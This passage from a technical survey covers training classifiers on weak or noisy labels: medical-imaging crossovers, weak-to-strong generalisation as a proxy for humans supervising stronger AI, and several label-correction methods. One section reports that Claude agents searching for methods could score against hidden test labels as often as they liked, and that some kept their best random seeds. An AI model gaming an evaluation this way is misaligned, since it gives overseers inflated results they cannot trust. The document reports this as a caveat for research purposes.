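COSINE did not do especially well here either. With Snorkel's labels, it beat plain fine-tuning by 2.9 points on TREC and 5.4 on Spouse, but by only 0.1 on ChemProt and by 1.3 or less on the other four datasets. The scores on Spouse also varied a lot between runs.

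### When weak labels do harm

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, found that weak labels past the crossover can do serious damage in medical imaging, rather than only waste effort as in the results so far. They trained smaller image classifiers on mixtures of experts' labels and weak labels from BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model that labels an image by scoring how well it matches descriptions such as "malignant" and "benign".

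The table shows results on PatchCamelyon, where the task is to tell whether an image of lymph node tissue contains cancer. The scores are the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for this task.

| Clean labels | Clean labels only | With 50,000 weak labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

With only ten clean labels, adding weak labels turns a nearly useless classifier into a fairly good one. With 100 or more clean labels, weak labels make the classifier worse, and the harm grows as more are added. For example, with 5,000 clean labels, adding 1,000 weak labels lowered the score by 0.016, while adding 50,000 lowered it by 0.096.

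BiomedCLIP's AUC on this task is about 0.84, and the classifiers trained mostly on its labels stayed close to that. Using a larger classifier did not help much. Across six architectures with 8 to 89 million parameters, the best score with at most 50 clean labels ranged only from 0.841 to 0.865.

Xu and colleagues explain the crossover with a simple model. Training on *n* clean labels leaves an error of α*n*^(−β) + ε, where α and β describe how fast the classifier learns and ε is the error that no classifier could avoid. Training mostly on weak labels leaves an error of δ + ε, where δ comes from the labeller's systematic mistakes and does not shrink with more weak labels. The two are equal when

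*n* = (α/δ)^(1/β)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the crossover is at 100 clean labels. Halving δ to 0.05 raises it to 400. A modest improvement in the labeller can therefore raise the crossover substantially, as it did with the rewritten ChemProt rules.

The crossover also comes late when the classifier learns slowly, even if the labeller is poor. It was between 20 and 50 labels on ISIC 2019, a set of skin images in eight classes. It was between 250 and 500 labels on NIH ChestX-ray14, where the classifier has to predict 15 labels for each chest X-ray and some of the findings are rare.

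The ISIC result is the least reliable of the three. With 100 clean labels and the standard prompt, the weak labels lowered AUC by 0.051 in the main experiment but raised it by 0.053 in a separate experiment comparing prompts.

Much of the harm probably came from how Xu and colleagues combined the labels. They trained on both kinds at once and weighted every example equally, so 5,000 clean labels alongside 50,000 weak ones made up only 9% of the loss. Continuous fine-tuning, BOXWRENCH's method, finishes by training on the clean labels alone. Xu and colleagues did not test that order, so we can't assume that BOXWRENCH's method would incur the same penalties.

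Filtering by confidence helped only past the crossover. On PatchCamelyon, keeping only BiomedCLIP's more confident labels raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6% but discarded about half the labels. Filtering slightly lowered AUC with 20 or fewer clean labels, but with 50 or more it reduced the AUC lost to weak labels by 0.01 to 0.03.

Better training losses did not move the crossover either. On ISIC with 1,000 clean labels, weighting examples by BiomedCLIP's confidence raised AUC from 0.624 to 0.664, and co-teaching raised it to 0.755, but training on the clean labels alone gave 0.854.

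### Patterned errors and uneven classes

Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with correct ones, which they corrupted at random to the same error rate. On PatchCamelyon, where 27.2% of the labels were wrong, the AUC was 0.938 to 0.958 with random errors and 0.841 to 0.854 with BiomedCLIP's errors. The gap on ISIC was as large as 0.195. Random errors also did less harm than real ones in the text datasets, the Hausa headlines and NoiseBench.

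On the chest X-rays, by contrast, BiomedCLIP's errors did slightly less harm than random ones, because the conditions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain condition. Flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves about 14 correct positives and creates about 274 false ones, so only 5% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP's labels reflected only whether each X-ray looked abnormal, but an abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show almost any of the conditions. For rare classes, crude labels can therefore be better than accurate labels with random errors added.

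Xu and colleagues used the same crude abnormality score as the label for all 15 classes, including "No Finding", which means the patient looks healthy and applies to more than half of the X-rays. The score is backwards for that class, and training on it gave an AUC of 0.284, far worse than guessing. Weak labels hurt performance on "No Finding" at every number of clean labels tested, but they improved the average over all classes until somewhere past 250 clean labels and still helped with pneumonia at 5,000. The single crossovers reported for BOXWRENCH tasks with many classes could hide equally wide differences between classes.

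### A test before adding weak labels

Xu and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether to use weak labels. An engineer trains one classifier on the clean labels and another mostly on weak ones, then scores both on the same clean validation examples. If the first scores higher, the engineer leaves out the weak labels. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 combinations of dataset, classifier, labeller and label counts.

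The score slightly overstates how well the rule works. The classifier used to represent the weak labels is also one of the 42 combinations on each task, so in those cases the rule compares the same numbers whose difference it is meant to predict. The rule is also least reliable when the decision matters most. With 10 or 20 clean labels on ISIC, repeating the experiment with a different random seed sometimes reversed the rule's result.

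## Weak-to-strong generalisation: a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak labels can also come from a language model less capable than the one trained on them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that labelled its data, a result they call weak-to-strong generalisation. It also learned some of that model's mistakes, much as BERT learns the mistakes of labelling rules.

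### A small model in place of human supervisors

The OpenAI researchers were mainly interested in how people could supervise more capable future models, rather than in getting cheaper labels. AI companies train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may not be able to judge whether the code is safe to run, in which case their ratings would be weak labels.

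In 2023 nobody could test this directly, because no model was broadly more capable than people. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on true labels for half of a dataset, and had it label the other half.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
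3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

A strong student might do well on weak labels because a large pretrained model already knows a lot about most of these tasks, so the labels may only need to show it which task to perform. But the loss rewards the student for predicting whatever its weak teacher would answer, including the teacher's mistakes.

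Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the difference between teacher and ceiling the student makes up:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

One of the smaller experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, as the teacher. A student built on a much better image network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, its ceiling, with true ones. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 42%. A second, weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The less accurate student has the higher PGR because it had less to gain from true labels. PGR is also unstable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling, since a one-point difference in accuracy can then change it a lot.

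### Results on three kinds of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 public language datasets, converted to two-class tasks, and on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. They also had the models predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

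| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Intermediate teachers |
| Chat preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the text of the answers |

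Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less on chess. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak chess teachers even made some large students worse than they were without fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by training a series of increasingly large models. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The method helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on chat preferences.

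On chat preferences, PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without being shown which answers people had preferred. Continued pretraining on unlabelled task text had similarly helped BERT with noisy labels.

The language results may be partly due to how easy the tasks are for a large model. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning.

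### The auxiliary confidence loss

The method that worked best on the language datasets trains the student partly on the weak label and partly on its own current prediction:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(weak label) + α × CE(student's hardened prediction)

CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the target in brackets. The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability for a class is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch falls above it, because the two classes are equally common. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

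The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy loss with a mixed target. For the review whose author loved every minute of a supposedly terrible film, suppose the teacher predicts a 0.3 probability that it is positive, the student predicts 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The student's hardened prediction is 1, so the target is (1 − α) × 0.3 + α × 1.

| Weight α | Target for "positive" | Gradient on the "positive" score |
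|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak label only) | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 |

Training on the weak label alone pushes the student strongly towards the teacher's mistake, while training with α = 0.75 barely changes the student's prediction.

Once α reaches 0.5, the target for the class the student favours can't fall below 0.5, however certain the teacher is. From then on, a review's weak label can't reverse the student's prediction for that review, although training on other reviews still can. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. The weak labels therefore matter most at the start, as they do in BOND and COSINE.

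The confidence loss works the same way when the teacher is right and the student is wrong, so it also protects the student's mistakes. It relies on the stronger model usually being right when the two disagree, which is more likely when the gap between them is wide. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. COSINE's penalty, by contrast, makes predictions less certain.

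Several methods from earlier sections did little here, though Burns and colleagues did not tune them carefully. Training only on the examples the teacher was most confident about helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Averaging the student's weights over training did not help, and neither did the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, which reduces the influence of improbable labels.

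### How far students copy their teachers

When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then fell well before it had seen all the data once. As in COSINE's initial training on IMDB, the model was learning the kinds of mistakes in its labels rather than memorising individual labels.

To measure the harm from overfitting weak labels, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on true test labels was highest. On the language datasets, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using weak validation labels to decide when to stop. On chat preferences, the gain was about 5 points. They call this "cheating" because true labels would not be available in the situation they want to imitate. The confidence loss made the stopping point less important. When the gap between the weak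 and strong models was wide, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 points without the confidence loss, but only about 5 with it.

Agreement between student and teacher also shows how much the student copies the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with the teacher on those 70. A student that gets 66 of those 70 right and repeats 18 of the teacher's 30 mistakes would answer 78 questions correctly but agree with the teacher on 84. Agreement above the teacher's accuracy is therefore a sign of copied mistakes, and Burns and colleagues often found such agreement after plain fine-tuning.

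The confidence loss made the student agree with its teacher less often, mainly on questions the teacher got wrong. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the true labels more often than they matched the weak labels it had trained on.

Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although a larger model has more capacity to fit them. Similarly, pretraining made RoBERTa slower to learn the rules' mistakes.

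A student that copies mistakes may still have learned something useful from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues froze the large model and trained a linear classifier on top, using true labels. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% on the original model and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Continuous fine-tuning, which trains on weak labels first and clean labels last, relies on the same effect.

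### Mistakes that are easy to copy

These results depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it improved very little on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

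A more extreme test added the teacher's answer to every question, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit every weak label by reading the answer in the question. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss.

The added sentence works like the keyword in a labelling rule. Burns and colleagues also flipped the labels of the longest texts. Length is another cue that is easy to learn, and students overfitted to those labels much faster than to a real teacher's.

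### What the comparison with human supervisors leaves out

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from so much human writing. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of a GPT-2-level model. Human supervisors' mistakes might therefore be much easier for a future student to copy, and the experiment with the added sentence shows how much that could harm the student's results.

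The second is that the pretraining data probably contained questions like those in the tests, with answers written by people. The data would contain no such answers for tasks beyond human ability. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this worry, because its students saw no image labels in pretraining and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But it tested only object recognition, which people can also do.

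The researchers also checked their methods against true labels many times during development. They limited this problem by holding back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end, but most weak-to-strong experiments depend on true labels in some similar way.

### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment in 2024 with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the OpenAI experiments, where the loss also had little effect on models this far apart in size.

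EleutherAI's other attempts to improve the student mostly failed. Ordinary self-training, in which the trained student relabels the data and training starts again, brought no consistent gain. Dropping the 10% of labels that differed most from the labels of neighbouring examples made the results worse, although a similar selection method had helped when the labels came from labelling rules.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found that the confidence loss helped GPT-2 series models only slightly. The paper reports better results from reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's probabilities and the weak label in the cross-entropy formula. If the student gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the weak label gives it 0.3, the gradient falls from 0.6 under standard cross-entropy to about 0.08, so the weak label has little effect on a student that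 is already confident.

On two mathematics benchmarks, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong models overfitted a weak model's wrong answers. Filtering out those answers could leave the student with poorer questions and make it worse at hard ones, presumably because a weak teacher gets mostly easy questions right. A two-stage method that improved both the answers and the questions reached a PGR of 100% on some models. Such results are still unusual, and *Trust Functions* (2026), which introduces a learned filter for weak labels, describes the gap between training on weak labels and training on true labels as persistent.

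### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. The task was again to predict chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the human researchers first spent a week tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, sharing their findings with each other, and reached 97% in five days.

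Some of the agents' methods build on ideas from earlier sections. One uses features of each example, such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student predicts the same label, to estimate how likely the weak label is to be wrong (78% PGR). Another favours labels that match those of neighbouring examples in the student's representation (75%).

The best method's PGR would probably be lower than 97% on new data. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result.

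Tests on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best method reached 94% on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. One of the leading methods raised the score of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, by half a point, which was within the noise.

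### Passing on what the teacher learned

Other methods from 2026 train the student on more than the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives each token. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) argues that a student that did this perfectly would behave exactly like the weak model.

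One way to avoid this is to pass on only the change that training made in the teacher. *Allspark* (2026) describes several such methods. In one, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student's target combines its own original token scores with the difference in scores between two versions of the weak model, such as before and after training. If training made a token more likely in the weak model, the target raises that token's score above the student's original score.

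Training on mathematics only with the new method raised the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.9 to 56.5, above the weak model's 51.8. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 54.4, so the new target accounts for only about 2 of the 17.6 points gained. On an instruction-following test, ordinary distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while the new method raised it to 27.0.

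### The expansion condition

These experiments don't explain why a student would correct its teacher. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their proof concerns a student that fits pseudo-labels while also giving neighbouring examples the same label. Two examples are neighbours if small permitted changes, such as slightly shifting an image or paraphrasing a text, can turn both into the same example.

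The main condition, expansion, requires that every small group of examples in a class has many neighbours in that class. For every group *V* that makes up at most a share *a* of its class,

*P*(neighbourhood of *V*) ≥ min(*c* × *P*(*V*), 1)

where *P* is the share of the class and *c* is the expansion factor. A second condition, separation, requires that permitted changes rarely alter the true class. The share of examples for which they do is μ.

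The theorem applies if fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, and if every group no larger than the wrongly labelled share expands by a factor of more than 3. For a student that minimises a suitable combination of disagreement with the labels and inconsistency between neighbours,

student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

If *b* is the largest share of wrong labels in any class, the formula uses the smaller of *c* and 1/*b*. With 10% of the labels wrong in each class, an expansion factor of 6 and μ = 0, the student's error is at most 4%. With a factor of 3, the bound equals the teacher's error, so it guarantees no improvement.

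Here is a small example with four positive reviews that are all paraphrases of one another:

| Review | Teacher's label |
|---|---|
| Friends told me this film was terrible. I loved every minute. | Negative |
| Friends told me this film was awful. I loved every minute. | Positive |
| Friends warned me off this film. I loved every minute. | Positive |
| Friends hated this film. I loved every minute. | Positive |

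If the teacher labels three paraphrases of a review "positive" and mislabels a fourth "negative", a student that treats paraphrases alike has to give all four the same label. "Negative" contradicts three of the teacher's labels and "positive" contradicts only one, so the student fits the labels best by correcting the mistake. The mislabelled review is a quarter of the group and its neighbourhood is the whole group, so the expansion factor is 4.

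### How a keyword rule breaks it

Now suppose the labels come from the "terrible" rule, and the only neighbours are these three:

| Review | Rule's label |
|---|---|
| Friends told me this film was terrible. I loved every minute. | Negative |
| Friends said it was terrible, but I loved every minute. | Negative |
| I loved every minute of a film my friends called terrible. | Negative |

A consistent student can fit all three labels by classifying the reviews as negative. The mislabelled reviews have no neighbours outside their own group, so the group's expansion factor is 1 and there are no nearby correct labels to counter the error.

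Correction can also fail because of the student. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a rule that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that learns one weight per word can fit this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights and all other words none. It would then learn nothing beyond the rule, and its prediction would change if a paraphrase replaced "horrible" with "dreadful".

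Burns and colleagues added a loss that penalised the student for answering rephrased questions inconsistently, but it brought no improvement on the datasets they checked. A large pretrained model may already be consistent enough, or the teacher may make the same mistakes on the paraphrases.

### Correcting labels and reaching unlabelled text

A keyword rule often gives no label to a paraphrase without "terrible". Wei and colleagues assume that every example has a pseudo-label. Lang and colleagues show that adapting Wei's theorem directly to rules would require the rules to cover at least two thirds of the text. Lang's analysis has no such minimum and treats correcting wrong labels and classifying unlabelled text as separate problems. It also allows inconsistent labels on some paraphrases, as long as the student gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbours.

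For wrong labels, the expansion factor measures how well the correctly labelled texts connect to the mislabelled ones in the same true class. Suppose the student gets some share of the correctly labelled texts right. Then more than *c* times that share of the mislabelled texts must have a neighbour among them. (The condition can ignore very small shares.) If the student is fully consistent and a share α of the weak labels is wrong, then under some further limits on the student's disagreement with its labels,

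student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5*c*)

For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong, *c* = 0.8 and the student disagrees with 16% of its labels, its error is at most 0.16 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 12%. If there is no connection between the two groups, *c* is 0 and the bound is 36%, which is the sum of the 20% and the 16% and holds without the theorem.

For unlabelled text, Lang and colleagues require connections to both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled texts. The simplest case is one where the student's mistakes are spread evenly, so that if it gets a share *x* of the unlabelled texts wrong, it also gets a share *x* of each labelled group wrong. On a two-class task it then disagrees with its weak labels at a rate of

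*x*(1 − α) + (1 − *x*)α

The student disagrees with a weak label when it contradicts a correct label by mistake or corrects a wrong one. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong (α) and the student disagrees with 26% of them, its error rate *x* must be 10%. We can therefore calculate the student's error on text that had no labels from its fit to the weak labels.

The theory was tested on IMDB, with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the teacher and a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's representations as the student. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

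| True class | Wrong weak labels | Expansion factor for correction | Bound on error, labelled reviews | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the formula. The student corrected many of the wrong labels on negative reviews, as the bound predicted. On positive reviews, the bound did not guarantee improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. The student did much better than guessing on unlabelled reviews of both classes.

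This result is encouraging but limited to a single dataset and a two-word rule. Lang and colleagues also had to estimate the expansion factor from a sample of possible students, because the exact worst case is too hard to compute. The estimate requires knowing which weak labels are wrong, so an engineer without clean labels could not use it to predict whether a student will correct its teacher's errors.

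### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Another line of theory relates the student's improvement to its misfit, which is how much its predictions differ from the teacher's labels after training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024) introduced this theory for squared error.

Suppose two paraphrases both have a true score of 1, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.3. A student that must give both the same score comes closest to the teacher with 0.6. The teacher's average squared error is 0.25 and the student's is 0.16. The improvement of 0.09 equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's.

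The example works because the student can give the correct answer, which is the same score for both texts. If the true scores were 1 and 0, the student would still choose 0.6 for both, and the misfit would still be 0.09, but the student's error would be 0.26, compared with 0.05 for the teacher. So disagreement with the teacher is good only when the student's restrictions match the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) makes the related criticism that these proofs often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

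*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated and that the student should not train for too long. The teacher may also contribute knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% could produce a student with 75%, and attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. This differs from the view that weak labels only bring out knowledge the student already had.

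### When the teacher saw different data

Weak-to-strong generalisation becomes harder when the teacher has learned a misleading cue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background. The exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group.

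In a simplified regression model, a student with enough weak labels provably always beats its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments on image classification supported this.

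Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student on the weak labels, select the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They report consistent gains across ten pairs of teacher and student when the two minority shares differed widely. The method doesn't require identifying which examples belong to the minority group, but it relies on the student being right when it is confident.

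## Labels and answers produced by large language models

Engineers can now ask a large language model to label texts without writing any rules. Unlike SuperGen's generator, which wrote a new text for each label, the model labels existing texts. It is usually larger than the classifier that trains on its labels. Some reasoning models also train on their own answers. In both cases, some of the labels or answers are wrong, and the errors tend to follow a pattern.

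### Errors without a keyword

A large language model would probably correctly label the review whose author loved every minute of a supposedly terrible film, because it uses the whole text. It is more likely to make mistakes when two classes are close in meaning. For example, it might label every article about a technology company's profits "technology" when the dataset counts them as business news. No single word would cause this mistake, and similar articles would all get the same wrong label.

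*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* compares several sources of labels for SemEval, where the task is to choose which of nine relations links two words in a sentence. The large language models labelled the sentences from instructions, without examples.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | BERT trained on them |
|---|---|---|
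| Random flips, spread evenly | 50.0 | 65.1 |
| Random flips to a similar class | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| 164 expert rules, majority vote | 82.5 | 84.1 |

When the label errors were evenly spread, BERT ended up 15 points more accurate than the labels it was trained on. With labels from language models, the gain was at most 8 points. Label accuracy was also a poor guide to how useful the labels were for training. The 405B model labelled the test sentences more accurately than the 70B model of the same generation, but BERT did more than 5 points worse when trained on the 405B model's labels.

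The expert rules were far better than any of the models on this task. But these models all date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

### SiDyP: several candidates for each label

The same study introduces SiDyP, which keeps more than one possible label for an uncertain example:

1. It fine-tunes BERT on the weak labels and records how far each example's representation lies from its labelled class during training. For mislabelled examples, this distance tends to be larger and to vary more.
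2. It sets aside the most suspicious examples. The engineer decides how many by estimating the error rate.
3. It finds each example's nearest neighbours among the remaining examples and turns their labels into a probability for each class.
4. If one class passes a threshold, it becomes the label. Otherwise SiDyP keeps the top two classes if their combined probability is high enough, or all the classes if it is not.
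5. It trains a second model, first on the examples with one label and then on all of them. Whenever this model predicts one of an example's candidates, that candidate gains weight.

For instance, the neighbours of an article on a technology company's profits might give "business" a probability of 0.55 and "technology" 0.40. SiDyP keeps both labels as candidates, with weights rescaled to 0.58 and 0.42. If the second model then predicts "technology" in all ten checks, the weight of "technology" rises to 0.63. SiDyP picks the label for that round at random according to the weights, so it can still pick the less likely candidate.

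The second model is a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to restore data from random noise. Training gradually adds noise to a label, and the network learns to recover the label using the text's representation and the weak label. For a new text, BERT's prediction replaces the weak label.

The table shows accuracy with labels from Llama 3 70B. The NumClaim task is to detect numerical claims in financial text, and the 20News task is to sort news posts into 20 topics.

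| Dataset | Llama 3 70B itself | BERT on its labels | Best earlier method | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumClaim | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| TREC | 81.8 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| SemEval | 47.5 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| 20News | 74.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.7 |

The researchers used noisy validation labels to choose every model, so the main objection from the 2023 re-test does not apply. Keeping several candidates accounts for only about 1.5 points of the gain on SemEval. On 20News, every classifier was less accurate than Llama, so the only reason to train one would be to save money.

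### When to correct labels and when to tolerate them

Correcting labels automatically can also add errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, tested the correction method SiDyP on AGNews articles labelled by Qwen2.5 7B. SiDyP raised the share of wrong labels from 19.0% to 29.9%, and the F1 score of a classifier trained on the labels fell from 78.6 to 61.7.

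CANOLA picks out labels that are probably right and uses them to estimate a noise matrix, which records how often each true class receives each label. It trains a network with this matrix until the loss settles. Then it blends the network's predictions with the current labels and repeats the process for about ten rounds.

The table shows the percentage of wrong AGNews labels before and after correction.

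| Source of the labels | Before | Vote among neighbours | SiDyP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| Classifier trained on a few clean labels | 12.3 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Clean labels spread to similar texts | 16.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Rules written by a language model | 44.1 | 33.6 | 29.8 | 16.4 |

The rule-made labels started with more than twice as many errors as Qwen's but finished with about the same number. Qwen's errors were hard to remove, probably because similar articles shared them. In that case, a vote among neighbours keeps the wrong label and may also overturn correct ones.

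The alternative is to leave the labels uncorrected and use a training method that tolerates errors, such as co-teaching. When Qwen models produced the labels, training on CANOLA's corrected labels beat four such methods on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. When the small trained classifier produced them, a noise-tolerant method did best on four of the five datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that correction helps when there are many errors. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but those for Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, do not. Although the small classifier's labels were wrong more often than Qwen's (47.1% against 40.0%), a noise-tolerant method beat correction by 2.2 points, so the kind of error probably matters too.

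Fewer wrong labels don't guarantee a better classifier. On a set of medical scans, CANOLA reduced label errors from 17.9% to 14.8%, but the F1 score of a classifier trained on the resulting labels fell from 86.8 to 82.7.

### A language model as a second opinion

The methods above correct labels mainly with information from the same noisy dataset. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, brought in outside information by asking a large model such as ChatGPT how confident it was in each class for every training text. Their method, LAFT, sorts the texts into three groups:

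- If the large model's preferred class matches the label, the classifier trains on the label as usual.
- If they differ and neither the large model nor the classifier is confident, LAFT keeps the label but gives some weight to classes that both models favour.
- If they differ and at least one of the models is confident, LAFT replaces the label with the large model's confidences. It also reinforces the classifier's own confident predictions.

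If a keyword rule labels an enthusiastic review negative because it contains "terrible", the large model will probably be confident that the review is positive. The review then falls into the third group, and the wrong label disappears, even if the classifier has already learned the rule's mistake.

Checking labels with a large language model works only if the model and the source of the labels make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of the labels in a four-class task are wrong, the model is wrong on 15% of the texts, and both kinds of error are random and independent. The model then agrees with the labels on 69% of the texts, and only 1.4% of those labels are wrong. If the labels instead come from another language model, and the checker repeats half of that model's mistakes, then at the same error rates the two agree on 85% of the texts, and almost 12% of those labels are wrong. The SiDyP study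 compared the errors of three language models on SemEval and found that they confused similar classes, so a second language model is a much weaker check on the first than it is on a set of rules.

### REALM: learning whom to trust

When several annotators label a dataset, their reliability can be estimated from the labels alone, as Snorkel does for rules. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate it while fine-tuning the classifier. REALM gives each annotator *i* a reliability β*ᵢ* between 0 and 1 and assumes that

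probability of the observed label = β*ᵢ* × *p* + (1 − β*ᵢ*) ÷ *K*

where *p* is the classifier's probability for that label and *K* is the number of classes. In other words, the annotator either gives the answer the classifier would give or guesses at random. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability and adjusts β along with the classifier. A label raises its annotator's β if the classifier gives it more than 1/*K*, and lowers it otherwise.

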